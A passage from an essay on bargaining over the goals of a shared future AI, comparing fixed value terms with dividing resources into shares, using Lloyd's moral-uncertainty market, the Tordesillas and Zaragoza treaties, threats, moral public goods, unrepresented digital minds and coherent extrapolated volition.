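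That doesn't settle what T should get instead. W never promised to protect T from surprises either, and W could lose a great deal by giving up the whole benefit of digital minds. Neither party put a value on the risk of such a surprise when they made the agreement, so they have no agreed value to use now.

If W had thought of digital minds before signing and kept quiet, the option would not have been strictly unforeseen, and T would have a different complaint. T would have unknowingly accepted a one-sided risk, and W would have a weak claim to keep all its winnings. But parties who have to share every profitable idea before signing have less reason to look for such ideas.

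An AI could tell these cases apart more easily if the parties recorded their forecasts and what each was staking. But the record might describe outcomes too broadly. Suppose T had given a 30% chance to "major advances in computing". W could say this covers digital minds, while T could say it was thinking of faster chips. A cautious rule would count something as a bet only if the parties had described it in enough detail to say how it would affect them.

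They might also limit how much anyone can lose on a bet they all understood. In the example with the two moons, T and W could agree that neither's utility will ever fall below 0.2. If the AI can mix its options by lottery, the winner then gets about 0.91 instead of 1. Each party's expected utility falls only from about 0.86 to 0.82, and neither risks losing everything. Tom, though, would probably have refused such a limit, because every dollar he kept for a small universe would have reduced what Eve was willing to pay him in a large one.

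## Dividing resources instead of fixing values

T and W could avoid many of these problems by agreeing on who controls which resources rather than on what the AI must do with them. Under a resource share settlement, each party uses its portion as it likes, and when the AI finds a new option, each party decides whether to spend anything on it. Nobody has to describe the option in advance, give it a probability or say what it would be worth.

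Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and T and W get 50 each. When they sign the agreement, the best good each knows how to make is worth 1 per unit to that party. An agreement with fixed value content names these two goods and requires the AI to spend 50 units on each. If the agreement divides the resources instead, T and W choose the same two goods. Then the AI discovers a good that is worth 10 per unit to W and nothing to T.

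| | W gets | T gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the discovery, under either agreement | 50 | 50 |
| After it, under fixed value content | 50 | 50 |
| After it, under shares | 500 | 50 |
| After it, if the AI maximises the sum of both utilities | 1,000 | 0 |

Under fixed value content, W would need T's permission to switch to the new good, and T could demand a large part of the 450 that W stands to gain. Under shares, W can switch without T's permission, and T loses nothing because it still spends its 50 units on the same good. New options hurt T under several of the bargaining rules because the AI used them to work out a new compromise. With shares, there is no compromise to rework, and an owner can ignore any option it dislikes.

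W gets its 500 only if it is free to choose. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. If a council could ban W's new good, W might get only 50 again. The example also assumes that T doesn't mind what W does with its half, that both halves consist of resources the parties already know about, and that nobody without a share has a claim to any of the resources.

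### A market among moral theories

The most developed formal model of such a settlement comes from Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, which is about what one person should do when she can't decide between moral theories. His example is J, a banker who gives away most of what she earns. She thinks there is a 60% chance that global health is by far the best cause, and a 40% chance that fighting climate change to help future generations is. Splitting her donations 60 to 40 seems reasonable, but Lloyd argues that the existing accounts of moral uncertainty don't reliably support it. For example, if J follows the theory she finds most likely, she gives everything to global health.

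Like Plant, Lloyd gives each theory an agent who controls part of J's resources. The agent's share equals J's credence in the theory, meaning how likely she thinks it is to be true. The agents can spend their shares, trade them and make contracts with each other, and their combined choices determine what J should do. In this case they have nothing to offer each other, so J splits her money 60 to 40.

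Contracts matter when the agents would otherwise work against each other. Suppose someone equally torn between two theories has 100 units to spend on three goods.

| | Value of each unit on theory 1 | Value of each unit on theory 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 10 | −10 |
| Y | 9 | 9 |
| Z | −10 | 10 |

If each agent spends its 50 units on its favourite, they buy 50 of X and 50 of Z, which is worth 0 on both theories. If they instead promise each other to buy Y, the result is worth 900 on both.

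Agents can also trade influence now for influence later. In another of Lloyd's examples, the person has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. Theory 1 values a unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1. Theory 2 values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. Without a contract, each agent buys its favourite of the two options on both occasions, and the result is worth 750 on either theory. But if theory 2's agent helps to buy D now in return for help buying F later, the result is worth 1,100 on both.

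Often several deals would be better for both agents than no deal, so the model needs a rule for choosing one. Lloyd tentatively proposes a rule he calls Position Maximin. The candidates are the Pareto-optimal outcomes that every agent likes at least as much as no deal. An agent's satisfaction with a candidate is the fraction of all candidates that the agent likes no more than that one. The rule selects the candidate that makes the least satisfied agent as satisfied as possible. Under this rule, two agents haggling over a single quantity, such as a price, settle halfway between the lowest and highest figures that both would accept. The rule uses only the agents' rankings, so nobody has to measure how much more one outcome is worth than another.

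A contract can also depend on an uncertain event. Lloyd describes a person who has 100 units now and a 20% chance of getting 100 more. One agent would suffer badly if the other spent half of the later units as it liked. It therefore gives the other agent control of all 100 current units in return for control of about 75 of the later ones if they arrive.

If they do arrive, Lloyd wouldn't hold the agents to that figure. He would rewrite the contract with today's evidence, as in the proposed repair to Tom and Eve's bet, which would lower the figure to about 55. Lloyd treats changes in credence in a similar way. If J comes to doubt a theory, the share held by that theory's agent shrinks as though J had always doubted it, and so do the agent's rights under old contracts.

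### What carries over to separate parties

T and W can copy the ownership, the freedom to trade, and the default in which each uses its own share. Like J's agents, they would sign a further deal only if both expected it to be better than the default.

But the parties have no credences to determine the size of their shares. They could divide resources equally, or in proportion to how many people each represents. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, expects a less attractive basis: each side's chance of winning a fight for total control. He sees no way around this, because a side that would probably win has little reason to accept less.

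Lloyd's revisions don't carry over well either. Rewriting an old contract would cheat a real party, as it would have cheated Eve. W shouldn't lose its property because T now finds W's values silly.

J's agents also don't need anyone to enforce their contracts. Suppose the person who should have bought D fails to buy any. Lloyd says she should still buy F later, because theory 1's agent has already received what it traded for, the right to determine what she ought to do. A party that had traded for real galaxies would want the galaxies, so T and W would need an AI that could make each of them deliver.

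Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop a version of the model that uses the Nash solution. The disagreement point is what happens if each agent spends its own share as it likes. In one case, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which it is good to create happy people, and anti-natalism, on which creating anyone is seriously wrong. She can give her savings to a fertility charity, a contraception charity or a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions she gives to each, the result is worth

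10f − 10c + 3m on total utilitarianism, and

−10f + 10c + 3m on anti-natalism.

If the agents act separately, half the money goes to fertility and half to contraception. The two donations cancel out, so both agents get 0. If they agree to spend everything on bed nets, both get 3. This is the Nash solution, because no other division gives a higher product than 3 × 3. As in any Nash bargain, the agents don't need an exchange rate between their values.

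T and W could use the same method without putting their shares at risk. However, it protects only what each can do with its own share, not what each gains from the other's cooperation. Suppose T could get only 0.5 by using its half alone, but T and W pool their resources for a compromise worth 0.7 to each. If W then discovers something better to do with its half, it may leave the compromise as soon as the contract allows, and T falls back to 0.5.

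If W promised never to leave, it would permanently commit its share to one use. That would fix values again, and W could not move its 50 units to a good worth ten times as much. Swapping resources for other resources avoids this because both owners stay free to change their plans.

Such swaps also help with choices that come up at different times. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person should treat all the choices she can make now as a single bargain. Jenny could then settle the killing and the donation together, and get the better result according to both theories. This doesn't help T and W when they have to decide about human bodies before either has thought of filling distant galaxies. But if they own shares, T can give W resources in exchange for W's say over human bodies, and W can accept before it knows how it will use those resources.

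### Dividing up space

A moral trade is an exchange that parties with different values each consider an improvement by their own values. The most ambitious proposals for moral trade concern the use of space. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people have common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority gets the Milky Way, where they build a future that is wonderful in familiar ways, and the utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they could hope for, and trade might make this possible even if the utilitarians started with much less than half of the resources.

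*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, gives a worked example of such a trade. It contrasts "mundane" values, such as raising children and going to parties, with "exotic" ones, such as maximising total wellbeing. Suppose the resources near Earth are worth 100 by mundane values and 1 by exotic values, while distant resources are worth 1 by mundane values and 100 by exotic ones. If each side gets half of both, each has 50.5. If the mundane side gets everything nearby and the exotic side gets everything distant, each has 100. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solutions both give this second division.

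The essay's author thinks a future like this is desirable but unlikely, and gives a rough probability for each of four premises.

| Premise | Author's probability |
| --- | --- |
| Resources go to whoever values them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have similar influence when the division takes place | 50% |
| They still want different resources at that time | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

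Multiplying these gives about 5%. The author calls the calculation naive and says that further thought could easily change it. The product is correct only if each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. One reader complained that the essay starts from an appealing future and then looks for arguments that lead there, and the author accepted the criticism as fair.

*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022), written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, makes a similar proposal. People would preserve Earth and some of the space around it for humans and other existing life. They would "radically optimize" everything else they could reach, rearranging matter to produce as much moral value as possible. Preserving even the whole Milky Way would take little away from the supporters of optimisation, since the universe has an estimated hundred billion to a trillion galaxies.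 Baum and Owe note that Nick Bostrom suggested something similar in 2014, preserving the Milky Way and devoting almost everything else to pleasure. They hope such a compromise could prevent a war over what to do with advanced technology.

Baum and Owe's basic proposal fixes what people may do on each side of the boundary, so it is not quite a resource share settlement. They consider what should happen if an AI spreading outwards from Earth discovers a better way to optimise. One answer is to leave the finished region as it is and use the better method only further out, which would surround Earth with rings built according to different ideas. That spares whoever lives in the finished region, but the region never benefits from the discovery. Under shares, its owner could decide whether to rebuild it. Baum and Owe also describe a version closer to shares, in which each faction gets a part of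 outer space, not necessarily of equal size, to optimise by its own values.

The parties could divide time instead of space, with mundane values in charge for the first million years and exotic values afterwards. *Stratified Utopia* rejects this because T's descendants would have to give up control after the first million years, whereas T wants to keep its region permanently, even if it needs only a small one.

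Tomasik thinks space would be easiest to divide before anyone launches the first self-copying probes. Once people have spread across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, one round of talks could take 110 million years. Inspectors might also be unable to prove that anyone in a distant galaxy had broken the agreement. But Tomasik doubts that an early agreement could last forever, because minds that keep learning for billions of years may change their goals.

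### Which differences make trade worthwhile

T and W can both gain from trade because T wants a small region near home and W doesn't care where its resources are. The size of the gain depends on how much of what it wants each can get without taking what matters most to the other.

Tomasik gives an example in which deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means removing most wild habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of taking control of the future. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so each side expects 50. As a compromise, the welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering animals, choosing those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If the ecologists consider the result 60% as good as total victory, both sides get 60 for certain.

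MacAskill and Moorhouse list other differences that could support trade even between very advanced societies. One group may want habitable planets, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful parts of space. One may want resources soon, while another is happy to wait. Some may be more willing to accept a risk that nobody can remove, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Differences in forecasts may matter less than they do now, because superintelligent advisers could bring people's forecasts closer together, which would mean fewer bets like the one between Alice and Bob about the colour of their cake.

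Parties gain much less from trade if they all value resources linearly, so that every extra unit is worth as much as the last, and don't care where or when they get it. Ivy and Noor, the two hedonists, are like this. Each rates her own favourite experience at 10 per unit and the other's at 1. If each has 50 units and uses them to make her favourite, Ivy gets 500 from her own units and 50 from Noor's, for a total of 550, and Noor gets the same. Swapping units changes nothing, because one unit is as good as another to both of them.

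They could gain from a third experience that both like, but only if both rate it above 5.5, because 100 units of it would then be worth more than 550 to each. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a hybrid good. One of their examples is a society whose members are both blissful and wise, which might satisfy both people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom. They think hybrids are unlikely to help much when each party's favourite use of resources is very specific. People with similar values can therefore be poor trading partners. Two people who value worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

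If linear parties can't gain much by trading, each ends up with roughly what its original share can produce, so the size of the shares matters much more. T's values may also become more linear as it gets richer or reflects for longer. If that happened, T would start to compete with W for distant galaxies.

Tomasik points out that some parties would refuse to divide resources. Suppose a party thinks the value of a happy brain rises with the square of its size. With half the matter in the universe, it could build a brain worth only a quarter as much as one made from all the matter. A coin toss for all the matter would be worth half as much as that largest brain on average, so the party would rather gamble. Tomasik thinks such values are rare.

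Sometimes both parties want the same place. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if anyone destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. *Stratified Utopia* accepts that giving either side more galaxies would not prevent this loss. Tomasik reports that offering people money to give up something sacred may make them even less willing to compromise, though they seem more willing to concede in return for something else they hold sacred.

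### What fixed terms can still offer

A resource share settlement lets an owner act on values it forms later, which can be a disadvantage. Suppose there is a 20% chance that T's members will come to want things that T would now consider worthless. T's 50 units are worth only 40 on average by its present values, whereas a fixed term would keep them at 50. T also has little to gain from flexibility, since it doesn't expect to want anything new.

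Suppose W has the same 20% chance of drifting, but also a 10% chance of discovering a good worth ten times as much. If its values don't drift, its share is worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 500, or 95, on average. The risk of drift lowers this to 76, which is still more than the 50 it would get from a fixed term. W should prefer fixed terms only if its chance of drifting is above about 47%.

A share protects T's resources from W, but it doesn't keep the values of T's members from changing. If they change their minds after careful thought, they may be glad that no old clause binds them to their earlier values. But an AI that could edit desires, or was simply very persuasive, might lead them to give up everything T had bargained for.

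*Stratified Utopia* suggests "firewalls" to keep people near Earth from receiving offers, arguments or even news from the outer regions. Those people would not know that other lives were possible, and by most standards of welfare their lives would be worse. The essay proposes to make up for this by moving them to an outer region when they die, if they would want that on reflection.

T could instead fix the terms for its own half and let W use the other half as it likes. W would keep its 500, and T would be safer from manipulation. But T would still have to write terms that keep their meaning when the AI finds new options, and T's descendants would have to live under those terms.

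Fixed terms can also secure goods that need everyone's participation. If a single user of some weapon could destroy everything, T gains little by banning it only in its own half. Less dramatic goods can have a similar problem. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives the example of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They all care somewhat about the same moral goals, but each cares more about private wishes and spends on those instead, though all would be better off if everyone spent on the shared goals. A term that committed part of every share to those goals could fix this, but the parties could write it only for goals they had already thought of.

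## Where a division of resources fails

Owning a share protected T when W discovered its new good, but only if both parties already knew which resources would matter and T didn't mind what W did with its half. If either assumption is false, dividing resources can be as bad as fixed value content.

### A line in the Atlantic and islands in Asia

In 1493, the year after Columbus first crossed the Atlantic, Pope Alexander VI drew a north–south line through the ocean and granted Spain the undiscovered lands to the west of it. Portugal objected, partly because the line left its ships too little room to sail around Africa. On 7 June 1494 the two crowns signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, which moved the line to 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain would own what its ships found to the west, and Portugal what its ships found to the east.

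Neither crown had to predict what it would find or promise to use it in a certain way. The negotiators had also thought carefully about discovery. The English text in Teaching Legal History's *Treaty of Tordesillas* covers lands "to be found hereafter" as well as known ones. It also has a clause for anything Spanish ships might discover in the next thirteen days. Any land they found east of the new line would go to Portugal if it lay within the first 250 leagues from Cape Verde, and to Spain if it lay in the remaining 120.

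But nobody wrote down whether the line continued around the far side of the globe. In the introduction to *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* (Blair and Robertson, 2004), which collects the main documents, the historian Edward Gaylord Bourne argues that the crowns did not mean to cut the world in half. In his reading, Portugal would explore eastwards and Spain westwards, and if they met, the land would belong to whoever had found it first.

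They met at the Moluccas, the islands in modern Indonesia where cloves grew. Portuguese ships arrived from the west in about 1512. Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese navigator working for Spain, then persuaded King Charles that the islands were so far east of India that they must lie in a Spanish half of the world. His expedition of 1519–22 reached them from the east, though he died on the way.

Even if both crowns had agreed to extend the line around the globe, they couldn't have told which side the Moluccas were on. Sailors could work out their latitude from the sun and stars but had no accurate way to measure longitude. In April 1524, according to records published by the Habele Institute, 23 deputies met on a bridge at the border to begin hearings about the islands, but they didn't settle the dispute.

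Charles needed money for his wars, so in the Treaty of Zaragoza of 22 April 1529 he gave up his claim to the Moluccas for 350,000 ducats from Portugal. The two crowns drew a second line 17 degrees east of the islands. *Tratado de Zaragoza* (Bernal, 2016) describes the deal as a sale with a right of repurchase. Bourne adds that if a better measurement proved either side's original claim, Portugal would get its money back and the contract would end.

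Portugal probably paid for islands it would have owned even under Spain's theory of two equal halves. Princeton University Library's *Lines of Demarcation* calculates that the two lines together gave Portugal about 191 degrees of the globe and Spain about 169, give or take 4. The second line was 17 degrees east of the Moluccas, so the islands were about 174 degrees east of the first line, within the 180 degrees of a Portuguese half.

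The second line also put the Philippines on Portugal's side, but Spain colonised them from the 1560s anyway. A friar who had sailed in the region warned Philip II that the treaty covered these islands, and suggested that he give a respectable reason for the voyage, such as rescuing lost sailors. The Philippines produced no spices, so Portugal had not occupied them, and it put up little resistance.

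An AI that enforced the agreement could have prevented this, and it could have measured longitude easily. But it could not have determined by measurement whether the line of 1494 was supposed to go around the world. The crowns could arguably have foreseen that question, since educated people knew that the Earth was round and Columbus had been trying to reach Asia. T and W might have less warning of the questions their agreement doesn't settle.

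For example, T and W might divide the stars equally by number. If the AI later learned to draw far more energy from black holes than from stars, whoever happened to have more black holes nearby would become much richer. T and W could guard against this by dividing space into many small regions and assigning them at random, so that each could expect about half of anything spread widely. But this wouldn't help with something that exists in only one place, as cloves did. T would also lose the single region near home that made trade with W worthwhile.

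If neither party owns the newly valuable thing, one could divide it into two lots and let the other choose. If the divider makes lots that it values equally, it is sure to get half of the thing's worth, by its own values, and the other party gets the lot it prefers.

The decision is harder when the thing is already inside someone's share. If owners had to split every unexpected gain, W would owe T part of the 450 it gained from its new good, and would have less reason to look for such goods. The parties could instead let owners keep the gains from new uses of resources they divided at signing, and split only new kinds of resource. They would then have to decide whether a black hole is a new kind of resource or part of the region around it.

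### When one party's use harms another

Suppose each unit W spends on its new good is still worth 10 to W but is now worth −2 to T, perhaps because T sees the good as an insult to everything it values. If W spends all 50 of its units on the good, W gets 500. T gets 50 from its own share and loses 100, which leaves it at −50.

The outcome depends on who has the right to decide. If T has a veto, W can buy its consent with resources. Each unit is worth 1 to T, so W has to hand over two units for every unit it spends on the new good. W hands over about 33.3 of its 50 units and spends the other 16.7, which gives it about 167. T gains 33.3 from the payment and loses 33.3 from the harm, so it still has 50.

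That is the smallest transfer T would accept. T could hold out for as many as 45 units, which would give it 85 and leave W with 50, the same as before. The Nash bargaining solution, with 50 each as the disagreement point, falls between these two amounts.

| | Units W spends on the new good | W gets | T gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the discovery | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| W has the right to proceed | 50 | 500 | −50 |
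| T has a veto and accepts the lowest price | 16.7 | 167 | 50 |
| T has a veto and they use the Nash solution | 10.8 | 108 | 67.5 |

If W has the right to proceed, T must compensate it for holding back. W loses 9 for each unit it moves from the new good to the old one. T could make up for this by giving W 0.9 of a unit, which W would spend on the new good for a gain of 9. But T would lose 0.9 by giving up the resources and another 1.8 from the extra harm, a total of 2.7, to avoid a loss of 2. T could require W to spend the compensation on the old good, but T would then have to hand over 9 units to avoid the same loss of 2. To stop W completely, T would have to offer it at least the 500 it expects, but W could get only 100 from the old good even with all 100 units.

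So T cannot afford to buy even a small reduction, and whether the result is 50 or −50 depends entirely on who holds the right. Dividing resources into equal shares doesn't settle who holds it. The parties also need a rule about harm, which is itself fixed value content.

If the rule covers only physical interference, such as debris or weapons that cross the boundary, T gets no protection from a use of W's share that it finds morally appalling. But if the rule covers everything a party dislikes, each party has a say in whatever the other does, and they would be back to governing everything together. Distance would solve the problem if T minds the new good only when it is nearby, but not if T objects to its existing anywhere.

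A veto also rewards exaggeration. If T convinces W that each unit spent on the new good harms T by 8 instead of 2, W will hand over about 44.4 units and spend only 5.6 on the new good. W gets 56, barely more than before, while T actually ends up with about 83. If T claims a harm of more than 9, W gives up the new good altogether, though a deal would have helped both. Even an honest party could collect resources from all the others if it hates much of what they do.

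The parties could let W proceed without T's consent as long as it compensates T for the harm. T could no longer hold out for a higher price, but someone would have to measure its loss. The parties would also have to decide which losses count, without knowing what W might invent.

### Goods that everyone wants and nobody buys

T and W might both value a complete record of every species that has lived on Earth. Suppose each has 50 units to spend. A unit spent on the record is worth 0.6 to each of them, no matter who spends it. A unit spent on a private good is worth 1, but only to its owner. If neither spends anything on the record, each gets 50. If both spend everything on it, each gets 100 × 0.6, or 60. But if W alone spends its units on the record, W gets only 30 while T gets 80, so each would rather leave the record to the other.

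They could solve this by matching contributions. If W adds a unit whenever T does, each unit T gives up buys two units of the record, worth 1.2 to T. Forethought's 2026 work on moral public goods, by MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor, shows how much more powerful matching becomes with many owners. (A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.)

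In their example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion equally, so each has $10,000. A person can spend money on basics such as food, on simulated copies of herself, or on a good that everyone values, such as new civilisations full of happy people. Her utility is

√x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g

where x is what she spends on basics, y is what she spends on copies, and g is what everybody together spends on the shared good.

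Without matching, a dollar spent on the shared good adds five trillionths to her utility, while a dollar spent on copies adds 0.025. She spends $400 on basics, after which another dollar of basics would also add only 0.025, and the remaining $9,600 on copies. Nobody buys any of the shared good.

With matching, everyone contributes a dollar whenever she does, so her dollar adds $10 billion to the shared good. This gives her 10 billion times five trillionths, or 0.05, units of utility, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. She now spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared good, and so does everyone else. Her utility rises from 260 to 505, even though she cares far less about the shared good than about her copies.

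This works only if enough people take part. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives the condition for a simple case in which people value private and shared goods linearly. If each person values a unit of the shared good at a fraction m of a unit of her private good, at least 1/m people must contribute. T and W, as two blocs, could fund only goods that each values at least half as much as its private good. If each bloc divided its share among a million members, the two million members could together fund goods that each values only one two-millionth as much as her private good.

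It is hard to get that many people to keep such an agreement voluntarily. They could sign a contract under which nobody pays unless everyone signs, but a single refusal would cancel it. If the contract requires only 90% of them to sign, each person can refuse and hope that enough others sign. Forethought modelled such a contract for 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their private goods, and found that it takes effect only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much, the contract takes effect about one time in 100,000, even though each signer would pay $1 for a benefit worth $900.

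Even if an AI made promises easy to enforce, people would still be tempted to let others pay for shared goods, and the AI might give them a new way to do so. If people expect to be asked to fund only the goods they care about, someone could alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about one of them. Others would pay for it, and the good she originally wanted would still exist. But everyone has the same reason to do this, and if everyone did, nobody would fund the good.

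MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor therefore favour a government that can tax people to fund shared goods, at least until someone finds a better method. T and W could include a tax in their settlement, perhaps a tenth of every share, and let the owners vote on how to spend it, so that T and W wouldn't have to name the goods in advance. But some owners would pay for things they consider worthless or bad, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

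People also would not necessarily choose the goods with the widest appeal. Suppose a nationalist values a unit spent on her nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on a good for everyone at 0.0001. She gets ten times as much value from matching contributions with a billion compatriots as from matching them with all 10 billion people.

The case for matching also depends on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a fairly fixed fraction of their income to charity, even when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought. If the owners of galaxies behaved the same way, matching would not lead them to give more.

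### Threats

An owner may also use its share to make something because another party hates it, or demand some of that party's resources in return for not making it. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

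The rule about harm affects how much an owner can gain from threats. Suppose W thinks of a project that would be worth 1 per unit to W, no better than what it already makes, and would harm T by 2 per unit. If W has the right to proceed, it can threaten to spend its whole share on the project, which would leave T at −50. T would do better to give W everything it owns in return for a promise to drop the project, which would leave T at 0. W would double its resources by threatening to do something it didn't particularly want to do. If T had a veto, W would gain nothing from the threat.

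Threats are most dangerous to views on which bad things count for much more than good ones, but they can be just as dangerous when something terrible takes very few resources to make. If 99 units of resources each produce 1 unit of good and the last produces 100 units of bad, the total is below zero.

It also matters whether a view limits how good the world can be. Suppose the limit is 100, and the world contains a million units of good and a thousand units of bad. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, the total is 999,000, so the world still reaches the limit of 100. If we apply the limit to the good alone and then subtract the bad, the result is −900, or 0 if the bad also has a limit of 100.

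MacAskill and Moorhouse use distinctions like these to ask how close the world might come to the best possible future if owners spend a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats.

| How the view counts value | Likely result |
| --- | --- |
| The good has a limit, good and bad go into one total, and bad does not count for much more | The future is probably close to the best possible |
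| The good has a limit, and good and bad count separately | The future is worth zero at best, and probably less than zero if the bad has no limit or a much larger one |
| The good has no limit, and bad does not count for much more | Uncertain, and unlikely to be close to the best unless the view's supporters gain a lot from trade |
| Bad counts for much more than good | The future is unlikely to be close to the best |

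These are conclusions from simple assumptions, not forecasts of how often people would threaten each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied threats in depth, and that researchers publish little on the subject because publicity could encourage threats. Even threats that nobody carries out can do damage. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

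Dividing power among more owners makes it easier to fund shared goods, but also makes it more likely that one of them is dangerous. Forethought's work on moral diversity considers an owner who could destroy almost everything of value, or threaten to. If one person in a million would do so, the chance of having at least one such owner is about 1% among 10,000 owners and 63% among a million. It guesses that the rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million, and considers it rather unlikely that a single owner could do so much damage. The other owners could try to guard against this, for instance by demanding a verifiable commitment before letting anyone leave the solar system.

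An agreement could forbid threats, but the AI would need a way to recognise them, such as asking whether an owner would still want to do something if nobody else minded. W would still make the good, which is worth 10 to it, but Alice would have no reason to mistreat the animals. The test wouldn't protect T from uses that W sincerely wants. An owner could also evade it by changing its own desires so that it really wanted what the other party hated. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevents threats, or that such a system would necessarily last.

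### What a mixed agreement would need

T and W could divide most resources into shares and agree on a short list of things that no owner may do. The easiest prohibitions to agree on would be those that each party would accept if the other did too. Neither wants the other to be able to destroy everything, and neither wants to be threatened. They could prohibit both without settling what makes a life good, though they would still need wording that covers weapons and threats nobody has yet imagined.

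T and W would find it harder to agree about W's new good, because T would want to forbid it and W would not. Requiring W to give T two units for each unit it used on the good would suit them better than a ban, since W would still get 167 and T would keep its 50. The list should be short because every addition gives one party more control over another's share, and a long enough list would turn the agreement back into fixed value content. The parties might still want a few rules about how owners treat beings who live inside their shares.

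The agreement would also need a rule for new kinds of resource. It could give each party half of anything valuable that the original division didn't cover, and leave the exact boundaries to be set once someone has found it. Zaragoza's refund clause, which let the parties settle on a division before they could measure what they were dividing, is also worth copying. T and W should agree on such a rule before the AI finds anything, while neither knows which of them would do better without it.

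## Beings nobody represented when the goals were agreed

A short list of prohibitions could protect T and W from each other without protecting anyone else, because an agreement can be efficient and fair for the parties who made it and still be a disaster for beings who had no part in it.

Suppose the devout country and the scientific country from the earlier example share an AI that learns to make conscious digital minds, which could staff their temples and laboratories. Neither country cares about the minds themselves. The AI can make none, make them and treat them well, or make them and keep them in misery, which takes slightly less computing power than treating them well.

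| | Devout country | Scientific country | All the workers together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No digital workers | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Workers treated well | 79 | 79 | 1,000 |
| Workers kept in misery | 80 | 80 | −1,000 |

When the disagreement point is 50 for each country, all five bargaining rules select misery, because both countries do best under it. Neither country wishes the workers harm, but treating them well would leave each country one point worse off, and neither has a reason to accept that loss.

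Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and no party worse off, so whether a change qualifies depends on who counts as a party. If only the two countries count, making miserable workers is a Pareto improvement on making none. If the workers also count, and a life of misery is worse for a being than never existing, making them is a Pareto improvement only if they are treated well.

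The workers are new claimants: moral patients that were absent or unrecognised when the parties made their agreement. Their interests can affect the AI's choice only if some party cares about them, though a little concern would be enough here. Suppose a country multiplies the workers' total utility by some number c and adds the result to its own. It prefers good treatment if c is above 1/2,000, because 79 + 1,000c is then greater than 80 − 1,000c. If c is zero, the AI makes the same choice however many workers there are.

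### Extrapolating the wishes of living humans

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want under better conditions. He imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is in box B. Someone who knows this and wants to help Fred would not simply hand him box A, since Fred would have asked for box B if he had known.

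The AI would extend this idea to everyone. It would model each person's mind and estimate what she would want if she knew more, thought faster, were more the person she wished to be, and had "grown up farther together" with other people. It would then act where these wishes agree and leave options open where they diverge. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%, so agreement isn't a simple majority. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement before making something specific happen than before preventing something.

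This appeals to parties who expect unforeseen options. T and W wouldn't have to say now what they think of digital minds, because the AI would work out what they would think once they understood such minds. In a later article, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky compares this to a dispute between two scientists about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would reject a figure halfway between, but they could agree that the AI should weigh the evidence.

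The AI can't extrapolate anyone's wishes until somebody tells it whose wishes to use. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret borrows Baum's point that designers who draw on many people's ethical views must decide who has standing, how to measure each one's views, and how to combine them. They can't ask the group to decide who has standing, because they would first need to know who is in the group.

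Yudkowsky would start by extrapolating the wishes of everyone now alive. Those extrapolated wishes could later change the rules, and a majority could choose to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees". On Arbital he gives his reasons for not including other mammals from the start. If people would come to believe that animals deserve a say, their extrapolated wishes will give animals one anyway. Including animals immediately might make a mistake permanent. Nobody knows what an extrapolated animal would want, and some might want to become god-emperors and rule over other, suffering animals. People also disagree about animals, so a builder who wrote one side's answer into the AI would give the other side a reason to fight for control of it.

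He admits that the people building the AI could use the same worries about mistakes and strange wishes to justify leaving out everyone but themselves. So his case for including only living humans depends on avoiding a fight. "Everyone alive" is a simple group for rivals to agree on, and it includes everybody who could object to being left out, since animals and the dead can't withdraw their support from the project.

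Young children and people in uncontacted tribes can't withdraw their support either, but he includes them because he thinks ignoring them would be unkind, they will have to live in the resulting future, and the children's relatives might take offence. Including them also keeps the boundary simple.

A commenter on Arbital doubted that any group is the obvious one to include. A rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, and a traditionalist could propose including every human who has ever lived. Someone with many children might ask to give weight to future generations.

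### A majority that doesn't mind torture

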